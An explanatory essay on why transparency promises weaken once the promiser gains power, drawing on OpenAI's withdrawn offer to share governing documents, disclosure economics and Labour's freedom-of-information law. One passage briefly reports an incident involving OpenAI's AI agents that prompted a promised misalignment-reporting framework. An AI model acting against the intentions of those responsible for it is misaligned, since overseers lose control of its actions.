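# Why transparency promises weaken after the promiser gains power or market lead

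## What is a transparency promise, and when has it weakened?

A transparency promise is a public commitment to publish information, grant access to it on request, or let outsiders check it. Political parties make such promises in opposition, companies while seeking users and investors, and research groups when they want others to trust their results. Some keep these promises, but others withdraw them once they become incumbents, meaning they already hold the office, market position or scientific standing that others seek. For companies, incumbency takes the form of a market lead, a position in which users, suppliers or rivals depend on a firm more than it depends on them.

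Transparency promises can lapse because staff leave, lawyers grow cautious, a scandal breaks or a whole industry changes its habits. Critics of a withdrawn promise usually conclude that the reason was the promiser's new power or market lead, and they may be right. Telling these causes apart takes care, even in the small, well-documented case below.

### OpenAI's governing documents

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. US nonprofits file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. Federal law requires them to show the return to anyone who asks. On Line 19 of the form's governance part, the IRS also asks whether and how they made their governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available to the public.

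OpenAI's answer for 2021 was "Documents available upon request," and its *Form 990* for 2022 gives the same answer. WIRED, a technology magazine, requested the documents in December 2023. OpenAI replied that its policy had changed. It sent only a narrow financial statement that left out most of its operations, according to the summary of WIRED's January 2024 story in RightsTech's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024). A statement for the nonprofit alone could show little, since the nonprofit reported expenses of about $1.3 million for 2022 while the companies it controlled built and sold the AI models.

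OpenAI told WIRED that the new practice dated from 2022. That is hard to reconcile with the 2022 return, which had an extended deadline of 15 November 2023 and still contained the old offer. Perhaps someone copied the previous year's answer without thinking. In the next return, OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2023, dated 13 November 2024, Line 19 instead reads: "No documents available to the public except as required by law." The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, and its *Form 990* for 2024 repeats the refusal word for word.

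OpenAI's conflict-of-interest procedure seems to have become stricter. In its 2022 return, OpenAI wrote only that its secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy each year and answered their questions. By the 2024 return, they had to complete a yearly disclosure form, and an audit committee oversaw the process. OpenAI may now handle conflicts better than it did when it offered the policy to anyone who asked, but outsiders cannot read the policy to judge for themselves.

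In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) of the US Congress asked for much the same material with more force. Its chairman, James Comer, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and gave the company two weeks to hand over every conflict-of-interest policy since 2015. Comer cited press reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had personally invested $375 million. Comer also cited a disclosure in court that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held stakes in two startups that Altman had backed. Whether or not those concerns are justified, they show why an outsider might want to see the policy.

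It was unclear whether anyone had ever taken up the offer in earlier years, according to a June 2024 WIRED follow-up that LeadingAge Ohio, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, passed on to its members. OpenAI might have refused in 2019 too. The wording certainly changed, but we can only infer that what a member of the public could have obtained changed as well.

### Promises to publish, to answer and to admit checkers

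OpenAI's offer on Line 19 was a promise to answer requests. Such a promise takes almost no effort to keep until somebody asks, and nobody can see a breach before then. Governments often make this kind of promise a legal duty through freedom of information (FOI) laws, which give the public a right to request government records, with listed exemptions. Without such a law, the person asking has no appeal when the holder of the documents changes its mind, as happened to WIRED.

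A promise to publish is easier to police, because anyone can see that a document has failed to appear. AI developers make many of their promises in this form:

- A system card, also called a model card, is the document an AI developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards.
- A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does about them.
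- Open weights means the release of a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others can run and modify it.

OpenAI made another transparency promise in September 2026, after an incident involving its AI agents. It said it would release a framework for reporting cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Fortune (2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, as saying that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover such events. If he is right, only OpenAI's own promise would oblige it to tell the public about the next one.

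With outside checking, the public normally sees only a verdict and has to take the evidence on trust. In AI, the usual checker is a third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. How much the public can rely on the verdict depends on who chose the evaluator, what the evaluator could see and whether it may publish an unwelcome result.

Some outside bodies can check on a company without its permission. The California Attorney General's Office spent a year and a half investigating and negotiating over OpenAI's plans to restructure, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The process ended with OpenAI making concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets. Because the office had legal powers over a charity's assets, OpenAI could not have ended the inquiry by changing a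 line on a form.

### How a promise weakens

A transparency promise has weakened when outsiders can obtain less information than its original wording would have given them, even if the promiser had a good reason, such as security or personal privacy. Openly withdrawing a promise is only one way to weaken it. The promiser's reason matters for judging the promiser, but that judgment can wait until the size of the change is clear.

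- Repeal: the promiser withdraws the undertaking. OpenAI did this with its new answer on Line 19, although it made no announcement and the public learned of the change from WIRED before it appeared in a tax return.
- Narrower scope: the undertaking survives and covers less. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models that have had further training for a particular use. Adler's complaint concerned a duty to test, but a developer that runs fewer tests also has fewer results to publish.
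- Delay: the information arrives late, sometimes after it could have influenced a decision. OpenAI promised its framework for incident reports "in the coming weeks", as Fortune reported. With a date that loose, a company can slip by months before anyone can name the day on which it broke its word.
- Vaguer content: a document or announcement still appears, with less in it. OpenAI's board let it be known that an audit committee would review conflicts of interest among directors and officers, but the company disclosed no details, according to the letter from the House Oversight Committee.
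- Non-compliance: the wording stands and the promiser ignores it. In December 2023 the offer of documents was still in OpenAI's latest tax return when the company turned WIRED down.
- Redefinition: the promiser keeps a word and changes what it covers. A developer that has promised an "open" model can release the weights, keep the training data and code to itself, and go on calling the model open.

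A single step can fit two of these headings, and a promise can pass through several in turn. Line 19, for example, went from non-compliance to repeal within a year. Any count of broken promises will probably miss most cases of vagueness and delay, because they leave very little evidence, whereas repeal leaves a dated text that people can quote against the promiser.

Changing a company's stated purpose is related to breaking a transparency promise, but the two should be treated separately. An analysis published by the Fletcher School at Tufts University examined OpenAI's decision to remove from its mission statement both a reference to safety and a claim that it was not constrained by a need to make money. Both phrases were still in its 2023 tax return. The edit took away a standard that outsiders could hold the company to, but it concerned safety and profit, so calling it a broken transparency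 promise would stretch the term too far.

### What would show that power was the cause

When an actor promises openness, gains power or a market lead, and then withdraws the promise, one explanation is time inconsistency, which means that a promise is worth making now but won't be worth keeping later. The actor may also have withdrawn the promise for reasons unrelated to its gain. Three comparisons help distinguish these explanations, and the OpenAI case is a fair test of how much each comparison can show.

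The simplest comparison is between the same actor's conduct before and after it gained power. This holds constant the actor's particular traits, such as its founders or legal form. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and refused WIRED's request for its conflict-of-interest policy about a year later, so the order of events fits the idea that promises weaken after the promiser gains power. But in November 2023 the board also removed Altman and then brought him back within two weeks. WIRED made its request almost immediately after this crisis, when many organisations with no market lead would also have become less open.

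Whether OpenAI's promise weakened after it gained power also depends on how we date that power. If power means no longer needing donors, OpenAI had it early. Contributions to the nonprofit fell from $49.9 million in 2018 to $3,066 in 2021 and $1,611 in 2022, yet the offer of documents stayed on the form in both 2021 and 2022. If power means wealth, OpenAI withdrew the promise well before gaining it. The nonprofit reported total assets of $22.7 million at the end of 2023, though that figure put no market value on its control of the business. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpts a New York Times report that it was the largest charity in the United States by December 2026, with $167 billion. Only the ChatGPT date closely fits the claim that promises weaken after the promiser gains power, and a researcher who picks the date after seeing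 the result can make almost any case fit.

Another approach compares leaders with laggards at a single moment. Anything that affects the whole industry, such as a new security threat or a trend in legal advice, affects both groups and so does not explain a difference between them. But leaders may have differed from laggards all along. If secretive firms are more likely to become leaders, leaders will look more secretive even if taking the lead did not change them. This comparison is barely possible for Line 19, because OpenAI's main commercial rivals are ordinary companies that do not file Form 990.

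The most informative comparison is between winners and similar actors that did not win over the same period. WIRED's follow-up provides a rough version. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that studies the effects of monthly cash payments to poorer households, and UBI Charitable, another nonprofit with ties to Altman, had both told the tax authorities for several years that the public could see the same three kinds of document on request. LeadingAge Ohio relayed that both later declined to provide them. Neither had captured a market, which is evidence against the idea that OpenAI withdrew its offer because it had become powerful. It is not strong evidence, because the three organisations are all linked to Altman and may have shared advisers, so a single decision could account for all three refusals.

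With more cases, a researcher can put the comparison into numbers. Imagine an openness score from 0 to 100. Winners fall from 80 to 50 after they win, and similar actors that did not win fall from 80 to 60 over the same years. The estimated effect of winning is the change among the winners minus the change among the others:

(50 − 80) − (60 − 80) = −10

Winners lost 30 points, but by this estimate they would have lost 20 points even without winning. The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had won. This is more plausible for two candidates in a close election than for OpenAI and a small research charity.

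### Famous betrayals and moving yardsticks

Even a careful comparison fails if its cases are a skewed sample. Journalists write about broken promises by well-known organisations because readers care about them. Suppose that 100 winners and 100 obscure actors each make a promise, and that 30 in each group break it. If reporters cover 20 of the breaches by winners and 2 of the others, anyone who relies on press stories will find ten times as many breaches among the winners, although the true rates are equal. WIRED, for example, reported on OpenResearch and UBI Charitable, which both had ties to the head of a famous company. Thousands of other nonprofits answer Line 19 every year, and no reporter tests their answers. Researchers can avoid this bias by listing the promises made at a given time and following all of them, including those that were kept.

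A second problem is measurement. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what AI developers disclose, changed its scoring between editions, so a lower score in a later year doesn't necessarily mean that a company disclosed less. Documents that change in several ways at once are also hard to score. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised OpenAI's revised safety framework for clearer risk categories and more attention to emerging threats, while Adler criticised the same revision for its narrower testing requirement. The revision would have raised a score for clarity but lowered one for coverage. Line 19 avoids this problem because the IRS asked OpenAI about the same three kinds of document before and after the change.

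## Why would an actor abandon openness after it has won?

A government can choose the best plan available and later find that it would do better to abandon it, even though its aims and information have not changed. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed how this happens when other people act on a plan before it is fully carried out. This time inconsistency gives an actor a reason to drop a transparency promise after winning, even one made in good faith. Leaders may also have more to lose from rivals who copy them, and some changes that coincide with a victory have little to do with it.

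### Promises worth making and not worth keeping

Kydland and Prescott's patent example is probably the easiest to follow. Before an invention exists, a government wants to promise patents, because the prospect of a monopoly draws money into research. Once the invention exists, the public would gain more if anyone could copy it. A government that always did what was best at that moment would therefore never honour a patent, and inventors who understood this would not rely on the promise.

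Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given what people have already done, and given that the policymaker will choose later policies in the same way. Their two-period version shows where the trouble comes from. Let π₂ be the policy in period 2, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions in the two periods, and S the value of the outcome to the policymaker. The early decision x₁ depends partly on what people expect π₂ to be. A policymaker choosing π₂ at the start would set:

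∂S/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂x₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁] = 0

When period 2 arrives, x₁ has already happened and nothing can alter it. The part that begins with ∂x₁/∂π₂ drops out, which leaves:

∂S/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ = 0

The two equations give the same policy only if later policy did not affect early decisions or those decisions did not matter.

A challenger's promise to be open after it wins can attract voters, recruits, donors or early users. Once it has won, it already has their support, so gaining that support is no longer a reason to be open. Openness may also hurt it more than before, because more critics are looking for mistakes and more rivals have a reason to copy it. *Dual Sourcing and Resilient Supply Chains* (2023) describes a gas supplier in the same position, which benefits from promising low prices until its customer has paid for a pipeline and then benefits from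 raising them.

Kydland and Prescott's policymaker takes the whole future into account and still abandons the plan, so short-sightedness does not explain the change. In their inflation example, a government that is free to choose its policy each year ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment, because people expect the inflation.

That last result makes it hard to explain broken promises by time inconsistency alone. If backers foresee that a challenger will become less open after winning, they should discount its promise from the start, and the challenger gains little by making it. A broken promise can have helped the challenger only if some backers believed it or couldn't tell which challengers would keep their word.

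### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a challenger's openness brings in $10 million a year through trust, recruits and users, and costs it $4 million through exposure and copying, for a net gain of $6 million. After it wins, the same openness brings in $3 million a year and costs $8 million, for a net loss of $5 million. If people will back only a challenger that is certain to stay open, it is worth promising openness for one year before winning and one year after, because the two years together net $1 million. But once the second year begins, breaking the promise saves the challenger $5 million.

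Let G be the saving from a breach, p the chance that outsiders detect it, and L what the promiser loses if they do. A promiser that cares only about money keeps its word when:

p × L ≥ G, or L ≥ G / p

If G is $5 million, a $5 million penalty is enough to deter a breach that everyone notices. If outsiders have an even chance of noticing, the penalty must be $10 million, and if they notice one breach in ten, it must be $50 million. A modest penalty may therefore be enough to protect a promise to publish, while a promise to answer requests, such as OpenAI's old offer on Line 19, needs a much larger one.

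Often the only penalty for breaking a promise of openness is a damaged reputation. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) builds on a 1981 model by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in which sellers maintain high quality because cheating would lose them profitable future sales. This incentive works only while customers can leave. Suppose a firm would save $5 million by breaking its promise, but would lose $20 million in business if it were caught while customers could easily switch. With an even chance of detection, the expected loss is $10 million, so the firm keeps its promise. If switching later becomes so troublesome that the firm would lose only $6 million, the expected loss falls to $3 million and the firm breaks its promise, even though the saving and the chance of detection haven't changed.

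Winning can weaken a promise of openness by reducing both the benefits of keeping it and the penalty for breaking it. If this happens in practice, actors would probably first abandon the promises that are hardest to check.

### Why silence should not pay

Another body of theory suggests that an actor with good news to report needs no promise. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie but may stay silent, or say only that a box holds "at least" some number. A buyer told that a box holds at least six apples should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer who is told nothing should conclude that the box is empty.

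The same reasoning applies to a group of firms whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If none of them discloses, outsiders value each firm at the average, 50, so every firm above 50 gains by revealing its quality. The remaining firms average 25, so those above 25 disclose as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain from disclosing.

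Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who may report or conceal facts about a product but may not misreport them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything the salesman holds back is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by revealing everything. This result requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

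In Grossman's model, even a monopolist discloses. Grossman deliberately chose one whose customers had never bought from it before and never would again, because such a seller has the strongest motive to mislead. The model therefore contradicts the common view that market leaders stop disclosing because nobody can make them. If leaders do go quiet, one of the model's assumptions must have failed.

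Unravelling applies only to facts that others can check. In Grossman's example, a doctor can prove which medical school he attended and where he ranked in his class, but he cannot prove that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. A pledge to be open next year is closer to the second claim. Unravelling may explain why a firm reveals its test results today, but it gives nobody a reason to believe the firm's promise about tests it has not yet run.

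Outsiders may also be unsure whether the firm has anything to reveal. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, explains a 1985 model by Ronald Dye in which some managers have no information and cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and pass for uninformed ones. An AI developer benefits from the same doubt whenever the public cannot tell whether it never ran a safety test or ran one and disliked the result. A promise to publish all results does little to remove that doubt unless the developer also promises to run the tests.

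Success could reduce the pressure to be open by bringing in people who don't know there is anything to ask about. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, modelled a monopolist whose product might have harmful effects that only some consumers know to look for. In their model, the firm is less likely to disclose when a larger share of consumers is unaware. A product that spreads from specialists to the general public probably gains many users who would never notice a missing document.

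### What happens when disclosure has a cost

In 1983 the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling stops partway if disclosure has a cost. This may be the expense of producing and verifying the information, or a proprietary cost, meaning what a discloser loses because rivals, critics or litigants can use the information. A firm will then reveal its quality only if that quality is far enough above what outsiders would assume from silence.

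Smith gives the general condition. If c is the cost and T is the quality at which a firm is indifferent between speaking and staying silent, then:

T − c = average quality of the firms below T

If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the firms below T have an average quality of T/2. The condition becomes T − c = T/2, so T = 2c, and only firms with quality above 2c disclose.

| Cost of disclosure (c) | Quality needed to disclose (2c) | Share of firms disclosing | Average quality of silent firms |
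| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 80% | 10 |
| 30 | 60 | 40% | 30 |
| 50 | 100 | 0% | 50 |

Raising the cost of disclosure from 10 to 30 halves the share of firms that disclose. The firms that stop have a quality between 20 and 60, so they are neither the worst nor the best. At a cost of 10, a firm with a quality of 55 ends up with 45 if it discloses and 10 if it does not, so it discloses. At a cost of 30, it ends up with 25 if it discloses and 30 if it does not, so it stops. Its quality has not changed, and an outsider would be wrong to assume that it had something terrible to hide. Silence also becomes less damaging as more respectable firms choose it, which makes it easier for the next firm to stop disclosing.

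More precise information, by contrast, makes disclosure more likely. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, reports a later result of Verrecchia's that the quality needed for disclosure falls as information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does a firm more harm. A developer with a vague impression of its model's risks loses less by staying silent than one with an exact measurement.

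The model also makes promises of openness hard to explain. Disclosure raises some firms' valuations and lowers others', so the average stays at 50. With c at 10, 80% of firms pay the cost of disclosing, an average loss of 8 across all firms. Smith points out that a firm would therefore prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. If challengers promise openness anyway, they must be getting something the model leaves out, such as users or recruits who would otherwise stay away. This is the same benefit that, on the time-inconsistency account, shrinks after victory.

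In theory, it is unclear whether winning raises the proprietary cost c, though people who explain a leader's secrecy by competition usually assume it does. In the slides, Smith treats this cost as probably negligible for a firm with a secure monopoly, since no rival can use what it reveals. The cost matters when someone might enter the market. Smith describes a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton with one incumbent and one potential entrant. If entry is cheap or the market already looks attractive, the entrant will probably come anyway, so the incumbent may as well tell investors its good news. If entry is expensive or the outlook seems poor, the incumbent's disclosure could determine whether the entrant comes in, so the incumbent may keep quiet.

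A leader's incentive to disclose also depends on the kind of news. Strong demand for a type of product encourages rivals, but evidence that one firm has made great technical progress may discourage them. A leader might therefore keep advertising its results but stop explaining its methods or revealing how much customers will pay. Counting its publications might not reveal this change.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It considers two periods. An incumbent developer supplies an AI model to a business that builds products on it, and in the second period an entrant competes for that customer. Early openness makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt, so the customer uses it more, but some of what the incumbent reveals also makes the entrant's model easier to adopt. Under the paper's assumptions, an incumbent that is fully open in the first period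 loses the customer even if it matches the entrant's low fee. In the second period, openness increases use without helping a later competitor, because there is none.

In this model openness can grow over time, the reverse of the pattern that critics of AI companies describe. An incumbent has most reason to be guarded when it is ahead and expects a challenge. I would be cautious about applying this to all transparency promises, though, because proprietary cost also includes exposure to critics and litigants. A secure leader may have no serious rivals and still attract lawsuits and congressional letters that a small firm would not. It could safely publish its methods but still prefer to keep its conflict-of-interest policy private.

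### Openness as protection against lock-in

Customers often hesitate to adopt a product that will be expensive to leave. They may have to train staff, convert files or build their own products around it. Contracts rarely fix every future price and condition, so a seller can attract customers on generous terms and exploit them later. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, call this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff".

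A seller can sometimes gain by making the later exploitation impossible. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, studied a monopolist whose customers must pay a setup cost to use a new product. The monopolist cannot guarantee low prices after customers have paid that cost. If the setup cost is large, the monopolist can earn more by committing itself to face competition later, for example by licensing a second manufacturer (a second source). If the cost is small, the monopolist can typically do as well without this commitment.

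An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the setup cost matters. A product is worth $100 a year to a buyer for two years and costs nothing to make. A sole seller will charge the full $100 in the second year. If setup costs $60, a buyer who foresees this will still pay $40 in the first year, and the seller collects $140, the product's full two-year value minus the setup cost. If setup costs $120, the buyer won't begin unless the seller pays it $20. The seller can make the sale without that payment by giving up its monopoly. If a second source would bring the second-year price down to $30, the buyer expects to be $70 better off that year and will pay up to $50 in the first.

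Publishing a design can reassure early adopters, as licensing it can. Farrell and Klemperer list free licensing after a delay and opening a technical standard among the ways a seller can do this. An AI developer that releases open weights gives its customers similar protection, since others can run the model if the developer raises its prices or closes down. The protection covers only what the developer has already released. The developer can keep the next version to itself, much as some software companies have changed the licence on later versions of a popular program.

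Once a firm has won, this kind of openness helps its rivals more than it helps the firm. Farrell and Klemperer explain this with compatibility, which lets users of one product work with users of another. If a leader has 80 users and a challenger has 20, compatibility gives both firms' customers a network of 100. The leader's customers gain 20 people to work with and the challenger's gain 80, so the leader loses most of its advantage. WordPerfect's maker sought compatibility with WordStar, then the dominant word processor, while WordPerfect was behind, and fought compatibility with its own challengers once WordPerfect was ahead. Farrell and Klemperer also cite work suggesting that countries do the same, preferring compatible technical standards when their own is losing and incompatible ones when it is winning.

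A leader that abandons openness may later return to it. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009), in *Avoiding market dominance*, simulated two firms that decided in every period whether to offer compatibility and then set prices. Customers arrived and left partly at random, so one firm could pull ahead by luck. Firms of similar size chose compatibility, and a firm with a large enough lead sometimes withdrew it. The smaller firm then cut its prices to catch up, which often made compatibility attractive to the leader again. Compatibility could last as long as network effects, the extra value a product gains from having more users, were not too strong. The simulated customers considered only present benefits, and customers who planned ahead might behave differently. Even so, the simulation gives a reason to expect less openness from a leader whose rivals cannot catch up than from one whose lead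 is fragile.

That seems to conflict with the theory of proprietary cost, in which a secure leader has little to fear from disclosure. The conflict arises partly because firms reveal different things. Compatibility lets rivals share the leader's users, which hurts the leader as long as it has any rival, while a research result does harm only if someone can exploit it. We may therefore learn little from evidence about compatibility when we study other kinds of openness, such as publishing a system card, which does not let anyone switch suppliers.

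Market growth may also delay a firm's retreat from openness. Farrell and Klemperer note that a firm which must charge everyone the same price has to balance exploiting its old customers against attracting new ones. Openness usually involves a similar trade-off, because a firm cannot easily publish a document for newcomers and hide it from everyone else. A leader in a fast-growing market still has many people to win over, so it is likely to stay open longer than one whose market has stopped growing.

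A firm's reasons for openness also depend on what it sells. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) contrasts OpenAI, whose business goal is to have the leading model, with Meta, which may treat advanced AI as a tool for other business goals. A firm in Meta's position could release a model and still profit from the services around it. If it later decided to sell access to the model, its reason for openness would weaken even if its market share had not changed.

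### Other reasons for the same retreat

All these mechanisms apply to an actor whose aims stay fixed while its circumstances change. Kydland and Prescott treat a change of administration separately, because new leaders may want different things. The policymaker in their model also understands the consequences of its actions from the beginning, but real promisers often don't. A party that has never governed may not know how much work a records request involves, and a young company may never have had a plaintiff's lawyer quote its own report against it.

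The information can also become more dangerous. Publishing the full details of a weak AI model may do no harm, but publishing the same details of a much stronger one could help someone carry out an attack. The promise may also have been insincere from the start, and winning only led more people to ask the promiser to keep it. These explanations lead to different expectations about when openness falls, who else becomes less open and what information is no longer published.

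| Explanation | When openness falls | Do similar actors that did not win retreat too? | What goes missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time inconsistency | Once supporters can no longer easily leave | No | Whatever costs the winner most to reveal |
| Higher proprietary cost | When someone able to use the information appears | Only if they face the same threat | Material useful to rivals, critics or litigants |
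| Learning in office | After disclosure has caused trouble | Yes, if they have had similar trouble | The kinds of record that caused it |
| More dangerous information | When the danger rises, whoever is leading | Yes, if they hold similar information | Dangerous details, while accounts and policies stay public |
| New staff or owners | Soon after the people change | Yes, if their people change | Whatever the newcomers value least |
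| Insincere promise | At the first serious test, even before a win | Yes, when somebody tests them | Anything inconvenient |

OpenAI's withdrawn offer to share documents helps test these predictions. A conflict-of-interest policy would not help an attacker and would teach a rival little, so exposure to critics explains the refusal better than danger or copying does. OpenAI refused soon after the board crisis, which would fit an organisation that had just learned how much scrutiny could hurt it. But OpenResearch and UBI Charitable made similar refusals, which suggests that the offers were insincere, or at least that nobody had thought hard about them. Time inconsistency remains possible, but on this evidence I would not rank it first.

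Some of the rival explanations are results of winning. A company may acquire new owners because it has grown valuable, and its information may be dangerous because its models are the best. A comparison between winners and similar actors that did not win would count these changes as effects of winning, which in one sense they are. But the right remedy depends on why the firm abandoned openness. A larger penalty can stop a firm from breaking a promise to save money, but it could also force a firm that is withholding dangerous information to publish it.

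Insincerity is hard to distinguish from time inconsistency because both can lead to a broken promise soon after a victory. Internal documents from the time of the promise would be the best evidence. Without them, a researcher can check whether the promiser hired anyone to do the work, set aside a budget or kept the promise when doing so was already inconvenient. The promiser's attitude to penalties is also informative. Grossman argues that buyers should suspect a seller who offers less than a full warranty, and one might similarly suspect a challenger that refuses to accept any penalty for breaking its word. But an honest promiser may also refuse because it wants room to respond to dangers it cannot foresee, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

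Learning and time inconsistency are easiest to tell apart when an actor loses its lead. An actor that has learned that openness is more trouble than it is worth will still believe so after a defeat, but one that retreated because its incentives changed should find openness attractive again once it needs new supporters. Companies rarely lose and regain a market often enough to test this. Political parties offer a better test because they move in and out of government regularly, and some pass disclosure laws partly as insurance against losing office.

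## Do parties keep the openness promises they made in opposition?

Many political parties promise a freedom of information law while in opposition. Labour's promise in Britain, among the best documented, took 26 years to become law. The law was weaker than the party had planned, but later attempts to cut it back have mostly failed.

### How Labour's promise became law

Labour first promised an FOI law in its manifesto for the October 1974 election, which it won. James Callaghan, who became prime minister in 1976, had little enthusiasm for the idea, and most other ministers thought it had "no votes in it" (Worthy 2022, *Three Harmless Words*). By 1977 the government had produced only a voluntary scheme for releasing policy information, and little was released.

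Labour renewed the promise after losing power in 1979. The Campaign for Freedom of Information, a pressure group, asked opposition leaders for specific pledges and publicised them to make them harder to disown. In 1992 Labour's home affairs spokesman said he could send the outline of a bill to the parliamentary drafters the day after the election. Tony Blair repeated the commitment in at least eight major interviews between 1992 and 1997. In a 1996 speech to the Campaign on the subject, he joked that everyone says such things before getting into power.

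Labour renewed the promise in every later manifesto, which suggests that its incentives had changed rather than that it had learned a lesson in office. But Neil Kinnock, who led the party from 1983 to 1992, had never been a minister, so the people who had learned the lesson may have left.

Labour won in May 1997, and Blair gave the policy to David Clark, a cabinet minister. Clark worked with Derry Irvine, the Lord Chancellor, who chaired the committee overseeing the plan. In December they published *Your Right to Know*, a White Paper setting out the government's plans. It proposed a wider right to information than most FOI laws elsewhere. Robert Hazell, a former official who had studied such laws, called it "almost too good to be true" and doubted that ministers understood what they had agreed to.

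Over the next year scandals began to hit the government. In July 1998 Blair dropped Clark from the cabinet and passed the policy to Jack Straw, the home secretary, who had opposed the plan in committee. Blair told Straw to cut it back and tried to exempt the prime minister's office. The draft bill of 1999 was much weaker, although MPs and peers then restored some of what had been cut.

| Feature | White Paper, 1997 | Draft bill, 1999 | After Parliament, 2000 |
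| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm that justifies withholding | "Substantial" harm | Harm | Unchanged |
| Cabinet papers | Open to requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Veto over release | None | Cabinet members and council leaders | Cabinet only, after consultation |
| Time allowed for a reply | Not settled | 40 days | 20 days |
| Ministers' power to add exemptions | None | Yes | None |
| Police and Parliament | Outside the law | Inside the law | Inside the law |

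The draft extended the law to the police and Parliament, but on most other points it would have given outsiders less information than the White Paper offered. Reformers in Parliament had limited room to resist, because Labour had a majority of 179 and its whips kept hinting that the government might drop the bill.

Ministers also agreed to delay the Act's start until January 2005, officially to give record keepers time to prepare. According to Worthy, they also chose the date because they expected to be out of office by then, leaving their opponents to answer the requests. Labour was still governing when the first requests arrived.

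The most generous version of the plan appeared seven months after the election, so winning office did not immediately weaken it. The retreat followed scandals and a change of minister, so learning in office and new staff could explain it just as well as time inconsistency could. The change of minister can't be the whole explanation, because Blair himself asked for the cuts. Labour may also have been less committed to FOI from the start than its speeches implied. Straw later wrote that the party had given FOI hardly any serious thought before taking power.

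### Hard to resist and hard to escape

Worthy argues that politicians find FOI laws hard to resist in opposition and hard to escape once in power. An opposition party gives up nothing by promising one, and the promise makes it look radical. Labour's promise also embarrassed the scandal-ridden government of John Major, which had rejected a full FOI law. Winning votes was a smaller part of the appeal. In surveys, 77% of people supported a legal right to information in 1991 and 81% in 1995, but Worthy thinks this support was broad but shallow. Labour's case therefore doesn't fit well with the simplest version of time inconsistency, which assumes that openness wins votes.

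In office, Labour could not quietly abandon the freedom of information policy that Blair had praised so often. Every later scandal would have reminded people of the missing law. Straw was tempted to scrap the bill in its final stages, but Blair asked how they could credibly explain dropping "a Bill with our names on it". Governments in this position tend to stall the law and weaken it in private, which Worthy describes as survival through dilution. Publicity did more to keep Labour's bill alive than to protect its contents, probably because newspapers can report a dropped bill more easily than they can explain a narrower harm test.

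Blair came to regret the Freedom of Information Act. In his 2010 memoir, he called himself a "naive, foolish, irresponsible nincompoop" for introducing it. He complained that journalists used it as a weapon and that officials could no longer discuss difficult decisions frankly. The evidence gives these complaints limited support. Members of the public are the largest group of requesters, and about 80% of requests go to local government. A committee of MPs that reviewed the Act in 2012 could not say with any certainty that it had made officials more guarded.

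Leaders may sincerely believe that freedom of information (FOI) causes nothing but trouble because of the requests they see. Worthy points out in *Why governments think that freedom of information is for nincompoops* that senior politicians see very few requests, normally the most controversial ones or those that concern the politicians themselves. If a government receives 1,000 requests and the prime minister hears only about the ten that cause trouble, FOI will look like nothing but trouble, although 99% of requests were harmless. Leaders could avoid this mistake by looking at a random sample of requests.

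In 2010 David Cameron promised the "most transparent government ever", and his government published around 23,000 datasets. This was real disclosure, but the government chose what to release, whereas freedom of information (FOI) requests let people ask for the information they want. Cameron later called FOI a "buggeration factor". In July 2015 his government set up a commission to review the FOI Act, which focused on fees for requests and stronger protection for internal policy discussions.

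*UK Commission Says Few Changes Needed in FOIA* (2016) reports that critics thought the government had stacked the five-person commission against the Freedom of Information Act. One member was Jack Straw, as Oxford University Press' *Freedom of information lives on* notes. More than 43,000 people signed a petition organised by Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, asking ministers to leave the Act alone.

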